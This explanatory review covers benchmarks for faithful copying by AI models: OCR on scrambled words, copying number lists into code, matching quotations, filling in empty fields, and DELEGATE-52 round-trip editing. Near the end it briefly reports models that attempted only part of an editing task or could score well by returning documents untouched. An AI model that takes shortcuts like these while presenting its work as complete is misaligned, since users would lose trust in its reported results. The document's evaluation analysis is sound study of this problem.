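Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems on the clean and altered pages. The table gives the smallest and largest increases in error rate for each type of system, in percentage points. A negative number means that a system did slightly better on the altered pages.

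| Type of system | English | Chinese (CER) | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general vision-language models | −0.01 to 6.90 | −0.22 to 8.63 | 1.30 to 5.10 |
| Five vision-language models specialized in transcription | 0.10 to 3.42 | −0.51 to 3.46 | 0.65 to 3.96 |
| Two traditional programs (one for Chinese and Korean) | 0.11 to 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.70 | 0.16 to 3.59 |

The researchers conclude that traditional programs are the most robust and general models the least, because general models have the strongest bias toward likely text. The English results mostly fit this, but there are clear exceptions, so a system's type is a poor substitute for testing it. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, never lost more than 0.23 points in English. In Chinese, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on altered pages than on clean ones. In Korean, the traditional program Tesseract had the largest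 increase in errors of any system on pages with random letters, and it already got 40 percent of words wrong on clean pages.

A test on clean pages can't replace a test on pages with scrambled words. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35 percent of words wrong on clean English pages. On pages with scrambled words, Gemini got 0.41 percent of the unaltered words wrong and Qwen got 2.18 percent.

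#### Rewriting and misreading

WER can't show whether a wrong word is a correction or a misreading, so the researchers sorted the errors on altered words into four groups:

| Group | Test | Example for "sdanartd" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | Matches the original word | "standard" |
| Close | Within two character edits of the altered word | "sdanart" |
| Moderate | Further off, but at least half similar to the altered word | "sdartxyz" |
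| Wrong | Resembles neither version | "window" |

On scrambled English words, the share of errors that were rewrites was zero for both traditional programs and for Gemini 3 Flash, 24 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 27 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and 58.6 percent for olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized in transcription.

These figures are shares of the errors, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of all scrambled words. olmOCR miscopied 4.8 percent of the scrambled words, so it restored the original spelling in only about 3 percent of all scrambled words.

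The sorting works best for scrambled words, because a misreading is unlikely to put the letters back in the right order. It is less reliable for similar-looking letters. If the page has "stsndord", a model that misreads the second "s" and the "o" as "a" produces "standard" without correcting anything. Partial corrections cause the opposite error, since they count as close or moderate.

#### Errors on untouched words

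Most of the extra errors fell on words that the researchers had not altered. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40 percent of words wrong on clean English pages, but 2.93 percent of the unaltered words wrong on pages that also contained scrambled words, a 7.3-fold increase and the largest for any general model. The increase for olmOCR was about ninefold.

On an average page, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about 16 errors among the 555 untouched words and fewer than two among the 44 scrambled ones. It would rewrite only about one scrambled word every two pages. Most of the rise in WER therefore comes from errors other than the rewriting that the test was designed to detect.

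Lee and colleagues suspect a shared cause, since systems that rewrote more also tended to make more errors on untouched words. But their rates for untouched words combine substitutions with deletions, so one skipped line looks the same as a dozen altered words. The rates also leave out insertions, so an invented sentence would not raise them. Lee and colleagues could have reported the three operations separately without extra work, because the alignment already contains them.

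#### Word length and internal representations

To study how rewriting happens, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was, then repeated the test with altered versions of the word. The model rewrote 4.9 percent of scrambled words and 6.0 percent of words with letters swapped for similar-looking ones. It rewrote no random strings, which contain no recognizable word to restore.

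The researchers also measured how much altering a word changed the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the page and the question at each of its 36 layers. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of 409 scrambled words whose final-layer representations were most similar to those for the normal spelling. In its early and late layers, the model gave the part of the image with the altered word more weight than it gave the normal spelling, so it had not overlooked the altered words.

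The model was more likely to rewrite shorter words. It restored 18 of 208 words with four to six letters, 2 of 63 with seven letters, and none of 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe a clean cutoff between seven and eight letters, but two restored seven-letter words are weak evidence for an exact boundary. Scrambling also changes a short word's representation less, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

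Some answers were unrelated words from elsewhere on the page, such as "robocalls" for "coverage" in an article about robocalls. The researchers say this happened because the altered word had become unreadable. But the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8 percent of normally spelled words, compared with about 4 percent of altered ones, so alteration explains only a minority of them.

The single-word task also differs from copying a page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 31 percent of highlighted scrambled words wrong, but only 4 percent when it transcribed full pages. The model's internal processing during the single-word task may therefore not be typical of page transcription.

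#### Exclusions, instructions and artificial errors

When a model refused or looped on any version of a page, Lee and colleagues excluded all versions of that page from that model's overall error rates. Gemma 4 E2B's Chinese results therefore cover 255 of the 500 pages. Excluding these pages is defensible for measuring the effect of altered words, because most models failed about as often on clean pages as on altered ones, but it also removes the largest omissions from the score.

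*AfriSwitch* (2026), a speech recognition test for African speakers who switch between languages, instead counts an empty transcript as a deletion of every word. Suppose a model returns nothing for one page in ten and copies the other nine perfectly. If the pages are equally long, its WER is 0 percent when empty outputs are excluded and 10 percent under *AfriSwitch*'s rule. A test that measures omissions should use *AfriSwitch*'s rule and also report complete failures separately.

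The main results also show only the models' default behavior, because the prompt did not forbid corrections. Forbidding them reduced the damage for two small Qwen models. Turning on reasoning mode as well made little further difference, because neither model produced any real reasoning before transcribing.

The altered words in FaithC4 also differ from most real misprints. Scrambling a word rarely produces another English word, but a typist can easily write "theme" for "them". Gemini 3 Flash made no rewriting errors on FaithC4's scrambled words, yet Gemini Flash 3.5 corrected "theme" in the DAISY Consortium's test. A model that scores well on FaithC4 may therefore still correct ordinary typos.

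The researchers checked their results against 150 real product documents, from which systems had to extract ten-character product codes. Across 12 systems, those whose performance had dropped more with random letters in FaithC4 tended to find fewer codes correctly (a rank correlation of −0.76). Systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than vision-language models that extracted the codes directly. But the direct models were all small, and Sonnet is much stronger, so better transcription may explain only part of the gap.

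## Missing and extra items in lists, records and quotations

Evaluators often count whole items instead of words when they score lists, forms and quotations, because a product code with one wrong character is as useless as a missing one. An *item* is whatever unit the evaluator chooses to score, such as a number, a field value, a sentence or a quotation.

### Precision and recall

Two fractions describe how well an output reproduces a set of items:

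*Recall* = items copied correctly ÷ items the output should contain

*Precision* = items copied correctly ÷ items the output does contain

An omission lowers recall and an addition lowers precision. A substitution lowers both, because a wrong item takes the place of a right one.

The altered passage of the leaflet has four sentences, each an instruction, and the model returned five. Only "Store below 25 degrees" matches exactly, so recall is one in four (25 percent) and precision is one in five (20 percent). Many benchmarks combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 22 percent here. If the specification allows "clinic" for "clinc", recall rises to 50 percent and precision to 40 percent.

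The longer the text, the less each error lowers these scores, as with penalty points. If the whole leaflet has 400 sentences and the rest are exact, recall is 99.25 percent and precision is 99 percent.

Recall alone also can't distinguish a missing instruction from an altered one. Under the formula, three of the passage's four instructions count as missing, but a reader would say the model changed those three and left none out. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to pair each altered item with its original, by position or word alignment. The passage then has no missing items, three altered ones and one extra.

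### The transcription-to-code experiment

Haque and colleagues used two prompts to measure recall when models copied numbers into Python code. In one, they presented the numbers as Python "Decimal" objects and asked for a variable declaration for each. In the other, they gave a plain list and asked for code to add the numbers, with a separate variable for each and no lists or arrays. They ran each of the eleven open-weight models 100 times per prompt at each list length, for a total of 6,600 runs across all models.

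| Numbers in the list | Average share found | Perfect runs, declaration prompt | Perfect runs, sum prompt | Runs with none of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 44.1% | 38.5% | Not reported |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% | 0% | 45.2% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 56.5% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. With 100 numbers, five models found at least 97 percent on average, while the other six found between 9 and 45 percent and never produced a perfect list. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced a perfect list in 94.5 percent of runs and a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters never did. The paper's figure for 300 numbers may be slightly too low, because its results for the individual models average 17.5 percent.

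#### Truncated outputs

Some long outputs contained many of the numbers but ended before listing them all. The best run of gpt-oss-120b found 271 of 500 numbers, and the best run of the smaller gpt-oss-20b found 259.

The results for 300 numbers support the researchers' suspicion that the models hit an output limit or tended to stop early. The two models' best runs at that length found 269 and 265 numbers, almost the same as with 500. If the models had been making occasional slips, they should have copied more numbers from the longer list. A ceiling of about 270 numbers would explain both results, and would make a perfect list of 300 impossible however accurately the models copied. The paper doesn't report the limits on prompt or output length, so the drop to zero perfect runs may partly reflect how the researchers ran the models.

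#### Outputs with none of the numbers

Other outputs matched nothing. With 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b found 214 in its median run but none in a quarter of its runs. Qwen3-Coder found none in 95.5 percent of runs with 300 numbers but in only 52 percent of runs with 500, so length alone can't explain these failures.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the list. The checker looks for each number with every digit intact, so a model that rounded all 300 numbers would score zero, as would one that refused or wrote placeholder code. These faults need different fixes, but the researchers didn't analyse the raw outputs, so they can't say how common each one was.

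### The chance of a perfect list

Haque and colleagues also apply the formula for a perfect copy to whole items instead of tokens. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, its chance of a perfect list of *N* items is

*q*<sup>*N*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.999, the chance of a perfect list is 90 percent for 100 items, 74 percent for 300 and 61 percent for 500.

The actual drop was steeper. On short lists, gpt-oss-120b made no errors across 20,000 numbers. Even at the pessimistic end of the resulting 95 percent confidence range for *q*, about 96 percent of its 300-number lists should have been perfect, but none were.

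On short lists, the formula can instead underestimate the share of perfect lists. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 found an average of 97.4 percent of the numbers in lists of 100. If it had missed each number independently, only 7 percent of lists would have been perfect, but 94.5 percent were. Its misses came from a few bad runs that each lost about half the list.

Both results suggest that many errors affect a whole run at once, because the model stops early or takes the wrong approach to the task. Mistakes may also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on long series of simple steps. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier steps, the model made more errors later, and larger models were just as susceptible. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when the model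 reasons before it answers. The steps in the 2025 study involved looking up values and adding them, so the effect may be weaker in copying, where the correct text remains in the prompt.

An evaluator should report both the average recall and the share of perfect lists, because errors cluster and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

### Faults the checker can't detect

The checker in the number test searches the generated code for each expected number and counts how many it finds. This measures recall but not precision. Suppose the source list is 12.5, 7.25, 9.75:

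| Output | Fault | Numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5, 9.75 | Omission | 2 of 3 |
| 12.5, 7.25, 9.75, 3.5 | Addition | 3 of 3 |
| 12.5, 7.25, 7.25, 9.75 | Duplicate | 3 of 3 |
| 9.75, 12.5, 7.25 | Changed order | 3 of 3 |
| 12.5, 7.25, 9.751 | Extra digit | 3 of 3 |

The checker scores the last four outputs as perfect, although they are wrong. It misses the extra digit because it accepts a number that appears inside a longer one. It would also accept the leaflet's tenfold dose, since "50" contains "5".

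These gaps can only make scores too high, so they don't weaken the finding that no list of 300 or 500 numbers was perfect. But some of the runs with 100 numbers that were scored as perfect may have contained extra or repeated values. Haque and colleagues suggest extracting the list from the code and comparing it with the source list. That would reveal duplicates and show whether the missing numbers were all at the end.

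### Newer tests of leading models

The number test included no leading closed model, but the Python-list test by Wen and colleagues, from June 2026, covered several, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used lists of 200 to 500 readings and a stricter score. A program extracted every number from the output and required the same sequence as in the source, so an addition, a duplicate or a changed order counted as a failure. The models did worse as the lists grew.

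These lists were unusually hard to keep track of because each repeated a cycle of two to ten values. The researchers also turned reasoning down or off for at least three of the models. Because of the repetition, a program that checked only whether each number appeared would give full marks to an output that stopped after the first cycle.

Random decimals have almost no repetition. Haque and colleagues regard this as a source of difficulty because nearby digits don't help identify a wrong one. But given the near-flawless copies of random letters in the tests by Guo and colleagues, leading models would probably do much better on 300 random decimals than the eleven open-weight models did. Neither newer study tested exactly that.

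### Matching a quotation to its source

When a model chooses what to quote, there is no fixed list of quotations it should return. An evaluator can still measure precision as the share of returned quotations that occur in the source. The result depends on how much a quotation can differ from the source text and still count as a match.

*SEER* (2025) tests models on picking out the words in a text that give evidence of an emotion. It counts an extract as a hallucination if it differs from the text in anything other than capitals and punctuation. Under the basic prompt, 16.3 percent of extracts from Phi-4-mini and 15.2 percent of those from Llama 3.1 8B were hallucinations. The rate was 5 percent or less when the prompt asked the models, all of them small, to highlight passages.

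The clinical-guideline study *Verifiable by Construction*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports how closely each quotation matched:

| Model | Exact, character for character | Differs in capitals, minor symbols or formatting | Contains an ellipsis | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
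| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 66.2% |

Haiku ranks above GPT-4.1-mini in the total but below it on exact quotations. Publishing the categories separately lets readers apply their own standard. Ellipses need particular care because a rule that accepted any ellipsis would count "Do … take with alcohol" as a quotation from the leaflet.

*Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses a much looser rule. Its program compares a quotation with each whole passage that the model was given. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The program labels a similarity of at least 0.8 "exact" and anything below 0.5 "inaccurate".

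Under this rule, the faulty leaflet passage, with the tenfold dose and the dropped "not", counts as exact because its similarity to the original is about 0.84. A word-for-word quotation of "Store below 25 degrees." counts as inaccurate because the sentences it leaves out lower its similarity to the four-sentence passage to about 0.38. Searching the passage for the quotation would avoid both errors.

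#### Where a quotation should end

When the user asks for a particular passage, the output must also begin and end in the right place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues score contract clauses and scientific passages by *exact match*, the share of outputs identical to the expected text. Before comparing, they remove blank lines and spaces at the beginning and end.

One of their comparisons shows how much exact match depends on the boundaries of the copied text. A mechanical rule copied the longest stretch of source text that continued what the model had already written. The rule can't misspell a word it copies, but it can't determine where to stop. Averaged over three small models, its exact-match score was 0 percent on contracts and 12 percent on scientific passages. Exact match also changed with the wording of the request. One paraphrase lowered Qwen3-8B's score on scientific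 passages from 77 to 56 percent.

Exact match gives no credit for a passage that runs one sentence too long. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which extracts passages from research papers to answer questions, instead calculates precision and recall over words. A small model trained for the task had a precision of 65 percent and a recall of 45 percent. Mistral Small, a general model, had a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 56 percent, so it found more of the relevant text but also returned more text outside the reference passages. Low precision in this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model invented text, because genuine text from outside the reference passage also lowers it. Measuring invention requires a separate check that every word occurs in the source.

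### Invented values for empty fields

Unlike an item in a list or quotation, a field in a form or record may have no value in the document, and the model should then leave it empty. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between fields that hold a value, fields that are explicitly empty ("null"), and fields that are absent from the output. It counts an absent field as an omission if the document has a value for it, and any value in a field that should be null as a hallucination.

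Suppose a model fills in a record from the original leaflet, which gives no maximum dose or telephone number:

| Field | Correct value | Model's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5 mg | 50 mg | Wrong value |
| Frequency | Daily | Daily | Correct |
| Storage | Below 25 degrees | (field absent) | Omission |
| Maximum daily dose | Null | 100 mg | Hallucination |
| Telephone | Null | Null | Correct |

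The model got two of the five fields right, or 40 percent. It returned three actual values and the leaflet has three, but only one matches, so precision and recall are both 33 percent. The gap between accuracy and recall can be much larger on a form with many empty fields. If 90 of 100 fields should be empty, a model that leaves every field empty is 90 percent correct but has a recall of zero. The clearest measure of invention is the share of fields that should be empty but that the model filled, which is one of two for the leaflet.

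Several benchmarks can't measure whether a model makes up values for information that the source doesn't contain. *LLMStructBench* (2026) has 995 test cases, but it describes their messages as containing all the required information, so a model never has to leave a required field empty. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) includes a set of receipts labelled only for company, date, address and total. It ignores anything a model returns for other fields, because a receipt may well contain more information than the labels cover. This avoids penalizing a model that correctly reports the tax, but it also misses a tax number that the model made up.

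*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) mainly scores models by the share of expected values they return exactly. An extra field doesn't lower this score, though it does affect a separate score for the record's structure. An embellished value does lower the main score. In one case, the source supported "country music artist" and a model wrote "American country music artist", which is valid in form but adds a nationality.

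#### List positions and unreadable files

Singh and colleagues compare lists position by position because order matters for receipts and timelines. If a model omits the first of ten different names, every later name moves up one place and the list scores zero, although recall is 90 percent. Ferguson and colleagues instead have a language model judge pair the items and list those that are missing or extra. This avoids the shift but relies on the judge's pairing.

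Output that a program can't parse affects scores even more. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. Overall, 4.6 percent of fields passed, compared with 72.9 percent in outputs that were valid JSON. Of the 210 attempts, 103 produced no valid output, so all their fields counted as failed. A stray comma caused 31 of these failures, and another 20 occurred because the document exceeded a page limit for Claude. No model produced valid output for the financial reports with 369 fields each, which supplied 84 percent of all fields scored. The 4.6 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how accurately models copy values. The 72.9 percent figure may be too high, because the valid outputs came mostly from easier documents.

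#### Correct fields and correct records

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports both the share of correct fields and the share of documents with every field correct. The two can differ greatly. If each of 20 fields has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, only 67 percent of records will be free of errors. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returned about 80 percent of values exactly, but only 47 percent of its records were entirely correct. A company that loads records into a database without checking them needs to know the share of fully correct records, while the share of correct fields is more useful to a clerk who will check each field anyway.

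## When different text counts as the same content

Suppose a recipe calls for 200 g of butter, and two models copy it into a new layout. One writes "0.2 kg" and the other writes "800 g". The first change is harmless and the second ruins the dish, but the harmless one has the larger edit distance, with four character edits instead of one. To accept "0.2 kg" and reject "800 g", an evaluator has to decide when different text counts as the same content.

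### Three tests of equivalence

Two texts are *equivalent* for a task if the specification accepts either in place of the other. To test this, an evaluator can apply a function *f* that removes the differences the specification allows, then check whether *f*(source) = *f*(output). The choice of *f* determines how strict the test is:

- **Exact identity:** *f* leaves the text alone, so every character has to match.
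- **Identity after normalization:** *f* applies fixed rules to the characters, such as merging repeated spaces.
- **Equality of parsed structure:** *f* is a parser, a program that converts text into labelled data, such as a set of ingredients with a name, quantity and unit for each.

The last column below assumes a parser that converts all weights to grams and keeps the order of the steps but not of the ingredients.

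| Change to the recipe | Exact identity | After merging spaces | Parsed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second space in "200 g" | Different | Same | Same |
| "200 g" to "0.2 kg" | Different | Different | Same |
| Ingredients reordered | Different | Different | Same |
| Steps reordered | Different | Different | Different |
| "200 g" to "800 g" | Different | Different | Different |

The parser's results match what most cooks would want, but only because its programmer made the right choices. Many recipes list ingredients in the order of use, and a cook who relies on that order would not call the reordered list the same. A parser also compares only what it records. If it has no field for remarks, it treats a copy that drops "contains nuts" as equal to the original.

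Text can also stay the same while the structure changes. A spreadsheet cell can show 560 because it holds a formula that adds up a column or because someone typed the number, and only the formula updates when the column changes. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that edit office documents, counts a lost formula as damage to the file even if the page looks right.

When the task is to copy text exactly, "0.2 kg" is still an unauthorized change, though an evaluator might grade it as neutral. Parsed equality suits tasks where the text has to change form, such as moving recipes into a database.

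Many studies replace the yes-or-no test with a similarity score and accept any copy that meets a threshold. Small losses can add up when a document is copied repeatedly. If each copy keeps 98 percent of the one before, every step passes a 98 percent threshold, but the tenth copy may keep only 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82 percent, of the original. Each copy therefore needs to be compared with the original, not with the previous copy.

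### Round trips

Laban and colleagues used parsers to measure how well models preserve documents over many edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python code, crystallography, subtitles and weaving patterns. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually 5 to 10 editing tasks. It also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of *distractor* files, which cover a related topic but are irrelevant to the tasks.

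Tests of editing usually need an expert to write the correct result for each task. The researchers avoided this by making every task reversible. In one environment, the document is the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both steps perfectly, the merged ledger matches the original.

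In symbols, a model *M* applies a forward instruction *x*<sub>1</sub> to the source *s*, then applies a backward instruction *x*<sub>2</sub> to the result *t*:

*t* = *M*(*s*, *x*<sub>1</sub>)

*ŝ* = *M*(*t*, *x*<sub>2</sub>)

A similarity function sim(*s*, *ŝ*) compares the reconstructed document *ŝ* with the source and gives a score from 0 to 1. The next round trip starts from *ŝ*, with a different pair of instructions. After *k* interactions, or *k* ÷ 2 round trips, the reconstruction score is

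RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub>).

The main experiment ran for 20 interactions and compared every reconstruction with the original document. The instructions never mention that anyone will reverse the edit. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the instructions require the model to record that information in a separate file.

### Parsers for 52 domains

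Each domain has its own parser and similarity function. For recipes, the ingredients and steps each make up 40 percent of the score, and the tips make up 20 percent. Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't change the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it.

According to the researchers, a change like the 800 g of butter can severely affect the score, but the weights seem to limit the effect. If a recipe has ten ingredients that count equally, one wrong ingredient lowers the score by at most 4 points out of 100, while losing all the tips lowers it by 20. The parser separates the harmful change from the harmless one, but the penalty still depends on how much of the document changed, as it does with word error rate.

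The researchers calibrated the parsers by deleting parts of documents. If they removed *K* of a document's *N* blocks, its score had to fall to 1 − *K*/*N* or lower, so a document that lost 3 of 12 blocks could score at most 75 percent. They don't describe a corresponding test for invented content.

The researchers also reviewed very low scores, and tasks on which every tested model did badly, to find correct outputs that the parsers had rejected. They then made the parsers more tolerant of details such as spacing, quotation style and capitals in keywords. This review is a good way to find unfairly low scores, but it would probably have missed errors that a parser ignores, because those errors leave the score high. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may go undetected for this reason.

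### Scores after 20 interactions

All 19 models lost content, and the average score after 20 interactions was about 50 percent. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
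| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models met it (17 of 19).

A short test would have ranked some models wrongly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten.

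The losses slow over time. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing 5.7 percent of what remained in each round trip, it would have ended at 56 percent instead of 71.5. One reason is that most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks come up twice. In a smaller experiment, four models repeated a single task for all ten round trips, and their final scores were 18 to 23 points higher than when the tasks varied. A workflow of 20 different edits might therefore do more damage than the main results suggest.

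#### Length, distractors and tools

The researchers then varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| No distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Basic set of tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens, no distractors | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens, no distractors | 90.1% | 59.9% |

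Document length made the largest difference, and the gap between short and long documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. This experiment covered only five domains, with one document per domain at each length, so the scores in between are noisy. For example, the 6,000-token documents did best after two interactions. But the difference after 20 interactions is too large to dismiss as noise.

Distractor files barely affected scores in the first round trip, but removing them raised the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points. A model may therefore do better in a copying test that supplies only the source than in an office folder full of similar documents.

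With tools, the same four models ended 3 to 9 points lower. They could list the files and open only the ones they needed, and they left most of the distractors unread. This should have helped them, so GPT 5.4's result with tools should arguably be compared with its 77.8 percent without distractors rather than its 71.5 percent in the main experiment.

### A few large failures

Most individual documents lost points in sudden drops, which the averages smooth into a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. They attribute about 80 percent of the total loss to such failures, which is the low end of their results. The share was 81 percent for GPT 5.4, 86 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97 percent for GPT 5 Nano.

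Only 38 percent of Gemini's runs had a critical failure within 20 interactions. Those failures lowered the average score across all runs by 19 points, or about 50 points per failed run. Few users would therefore receive a document close to Gemini's average of 80.9 percent. Most would get one with much smaller losses, and a sizeable minority would get one with half its content missing or wrong.

"Critical" refers to harm in MQM, but in DELEGATE-52 it refers to a large drop in score. Changing the butter from 200 g to 800 g would probably lower the score too little to count as a critical failure, and so might changing the dose in a patient leaflet. Losing a long list of cooking tips would count, although the dish would still turn out well. The finding that a few large failures cause most of the loss is about the amount of content affected, so it doesn't show that small errors are unimportant.

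Some of the large drops may also come from formatting. The researchers' list of failure types includes syntax errors, and a misplaced bracket can stop a parser from reading a file whose values are all correct. This is a serious fault for someone who needs to load the file into a program, but not for someone who only wants to read it.

The scores sometimes rose, too. GPT 5.4's drops add up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but its net loss was 28.5, so later round trips must have recovered about 4 points. A model can only guess at content that is no longer in the document, so a later edit more likely restored a format that the parser could read.

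### Deletion and corruption

The researchers also asked how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from wrong content. In 38 domains, they counted the main elements of each document, such as the entries in a ledger, and calculated

coverage = min(*n*<sub>output</sub> ÷ *n*<sub>source</sub>, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − *s*

where the two *n*s are the numbers of elements and *s* is now the reconstruction score. Deletion and corruption add up to the total loss, 1 − *s*. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The researchers conclude that weaker models mainly delete content and frontier models mainly corrupt it.

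The formula compares only the totals, so an added element can hide a deleted one. Take a recipe with ten ingredients, and let the score be the number of correct ingredients divided by the length of the longer list:

| Fault | Score | Coverage | Deletion | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ingredients dropped | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Two ingredients altered | 80% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Two dropped, two others listed twice | 80% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
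| Two invented, none dropped | 83% | 100% | 0% | 17% |

The third recipe is missing two ingredients, but the formula gives zero deletion. The fourth contains every original ingredient unaltered, yet the formula gives 17 percent corruption. Measured deletion is therefore a minimum, and "corruption" is all the remaining loss, including any loss from additions.

A separate analysis partly avoids this problem. The researchers gave individual failures one of 11 labels. They counted two of these, content loss and truncation, as deletion, and the other nine, including hallucination, duplicated content and reordering, as corruption. Deletion accounted for 28 percent of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43 percent for GPT-4o.

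They regard this as support for the first analysis. It does support the figure for Opus, but deletion's share of GPT-4o's failures falls from at least 70 percent to 43 percent. A few enormous deletions could explain the gap, because one method weights failures by the amount lost and the other counts each failure once. Still, the claim that weaker models mainly delete content holds for the amount lost but not for the number of failures.

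Hallucinated and duplicated content already had its own labels, so the researchers could have reported additions separately. Pairing the elements one by one, as with any list, would also give the third recipe two omissions and two additions.

### Generic similarity measures and a model judge

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a ready-made measure would do. They took 9,851 reconstructed documents, spread evenly over the domains and the range of scores, and rated them again with several generic methods:

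- edit distance between characters
- ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order
- embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers
- BERTScore, which matches individual words by their embeddings
- GPT 5.4 and GPT 5 Nano as judges, asked to rate how far the two texts were equivalent

GPT 5.4's ranking of the documents agreed most closely with the parsers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 means identical order). But many documents were easy to rate because they were obviously too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 documents within 20 percent of the original's length, GPT 5.4's correlation fell to 0.47. Edit distance and ROUGE-L reached about 0.40, and BERTScore, which used only the first 512 tokens of each document, reached 0.28.

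Edit distance and ROUGE-L scored documents too low when they differed in form but not in content, while embeddings and the model judges scored documents too high when they looked right but contained consequential errors.

This comparison treats the parsers as correct, so it shows only that the methods give different scores. If GPT 5.4 gave 50 points to a recipe with 800 g of butter and the parser gave it 96, GPT 5.4's score would count as wrong, although a cook might agree with it. Human ratings of the same documents would have helped settle such cases, but the researchers collected none.

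Evaluators also have less reason to reject edit distance when the task is exact copying. If the user asked for the recipe word for word, a reordered list should get a low score.

### The step that failed

You can't tell from a low score whether the model made its mistake while making the edit or while undoing it. If a payment is missing from the final Hack Club ledger, the model may have left it out when splitting the ledger or lost it when merging the files. This limitation is acknowledged in the paper, and commenters also raised it in a Hacker News discussion of the paper in May 2026.

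For some tasks, an evaluator could find the faulty step by checking the intermediate files. After a correct split, every payment should appear in exactly one category file, and a parser can confirm this without an expert's answer, but it can't confirm that each payment is in the right category.

A high score can also mislead, because a model that returned the document untouched in both steps would score 100 percent. To see how often models took shortcuts, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 single steps. The model had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8 percent of them, but the attempt was only partial in 16.7 percent of all steps. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the researchers say their scores may somewhat overstate what the models can do.

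Zhu and colleagues tested code editing without round trips. They inserted small faults into working programs, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or making a loop run once too often. Because they knew the smallest correct repair in advance, a single edit was enough to show what else the model changed. This method depends on inserting faults automatically, which is easier in a program than in a contract.

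### Tasks harder than copying

The DELEGATE-52 scores also aren't error rates for copying, because some tasks require a model to convert a ledger into euros, sort payments into categories or rewrite a file in another format. A model could copy every name and date correctly and still lose points for bad arithmetic. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 94.0 percent on tasks that involved one kind of operation and 82.6 percent on tasks that combined five.

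In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.2 did better on documents with many repeated phrases, whereas Wen and colleagues found that repetition makes exact copying harder. This may be because the repetitive documents in DELEGATE-52 tend to be structured files, which models handled better than ordinary prose. Repeated field names also differ from a long block of text that repeats with slight changes, because the values between them help a model track its position in the text.

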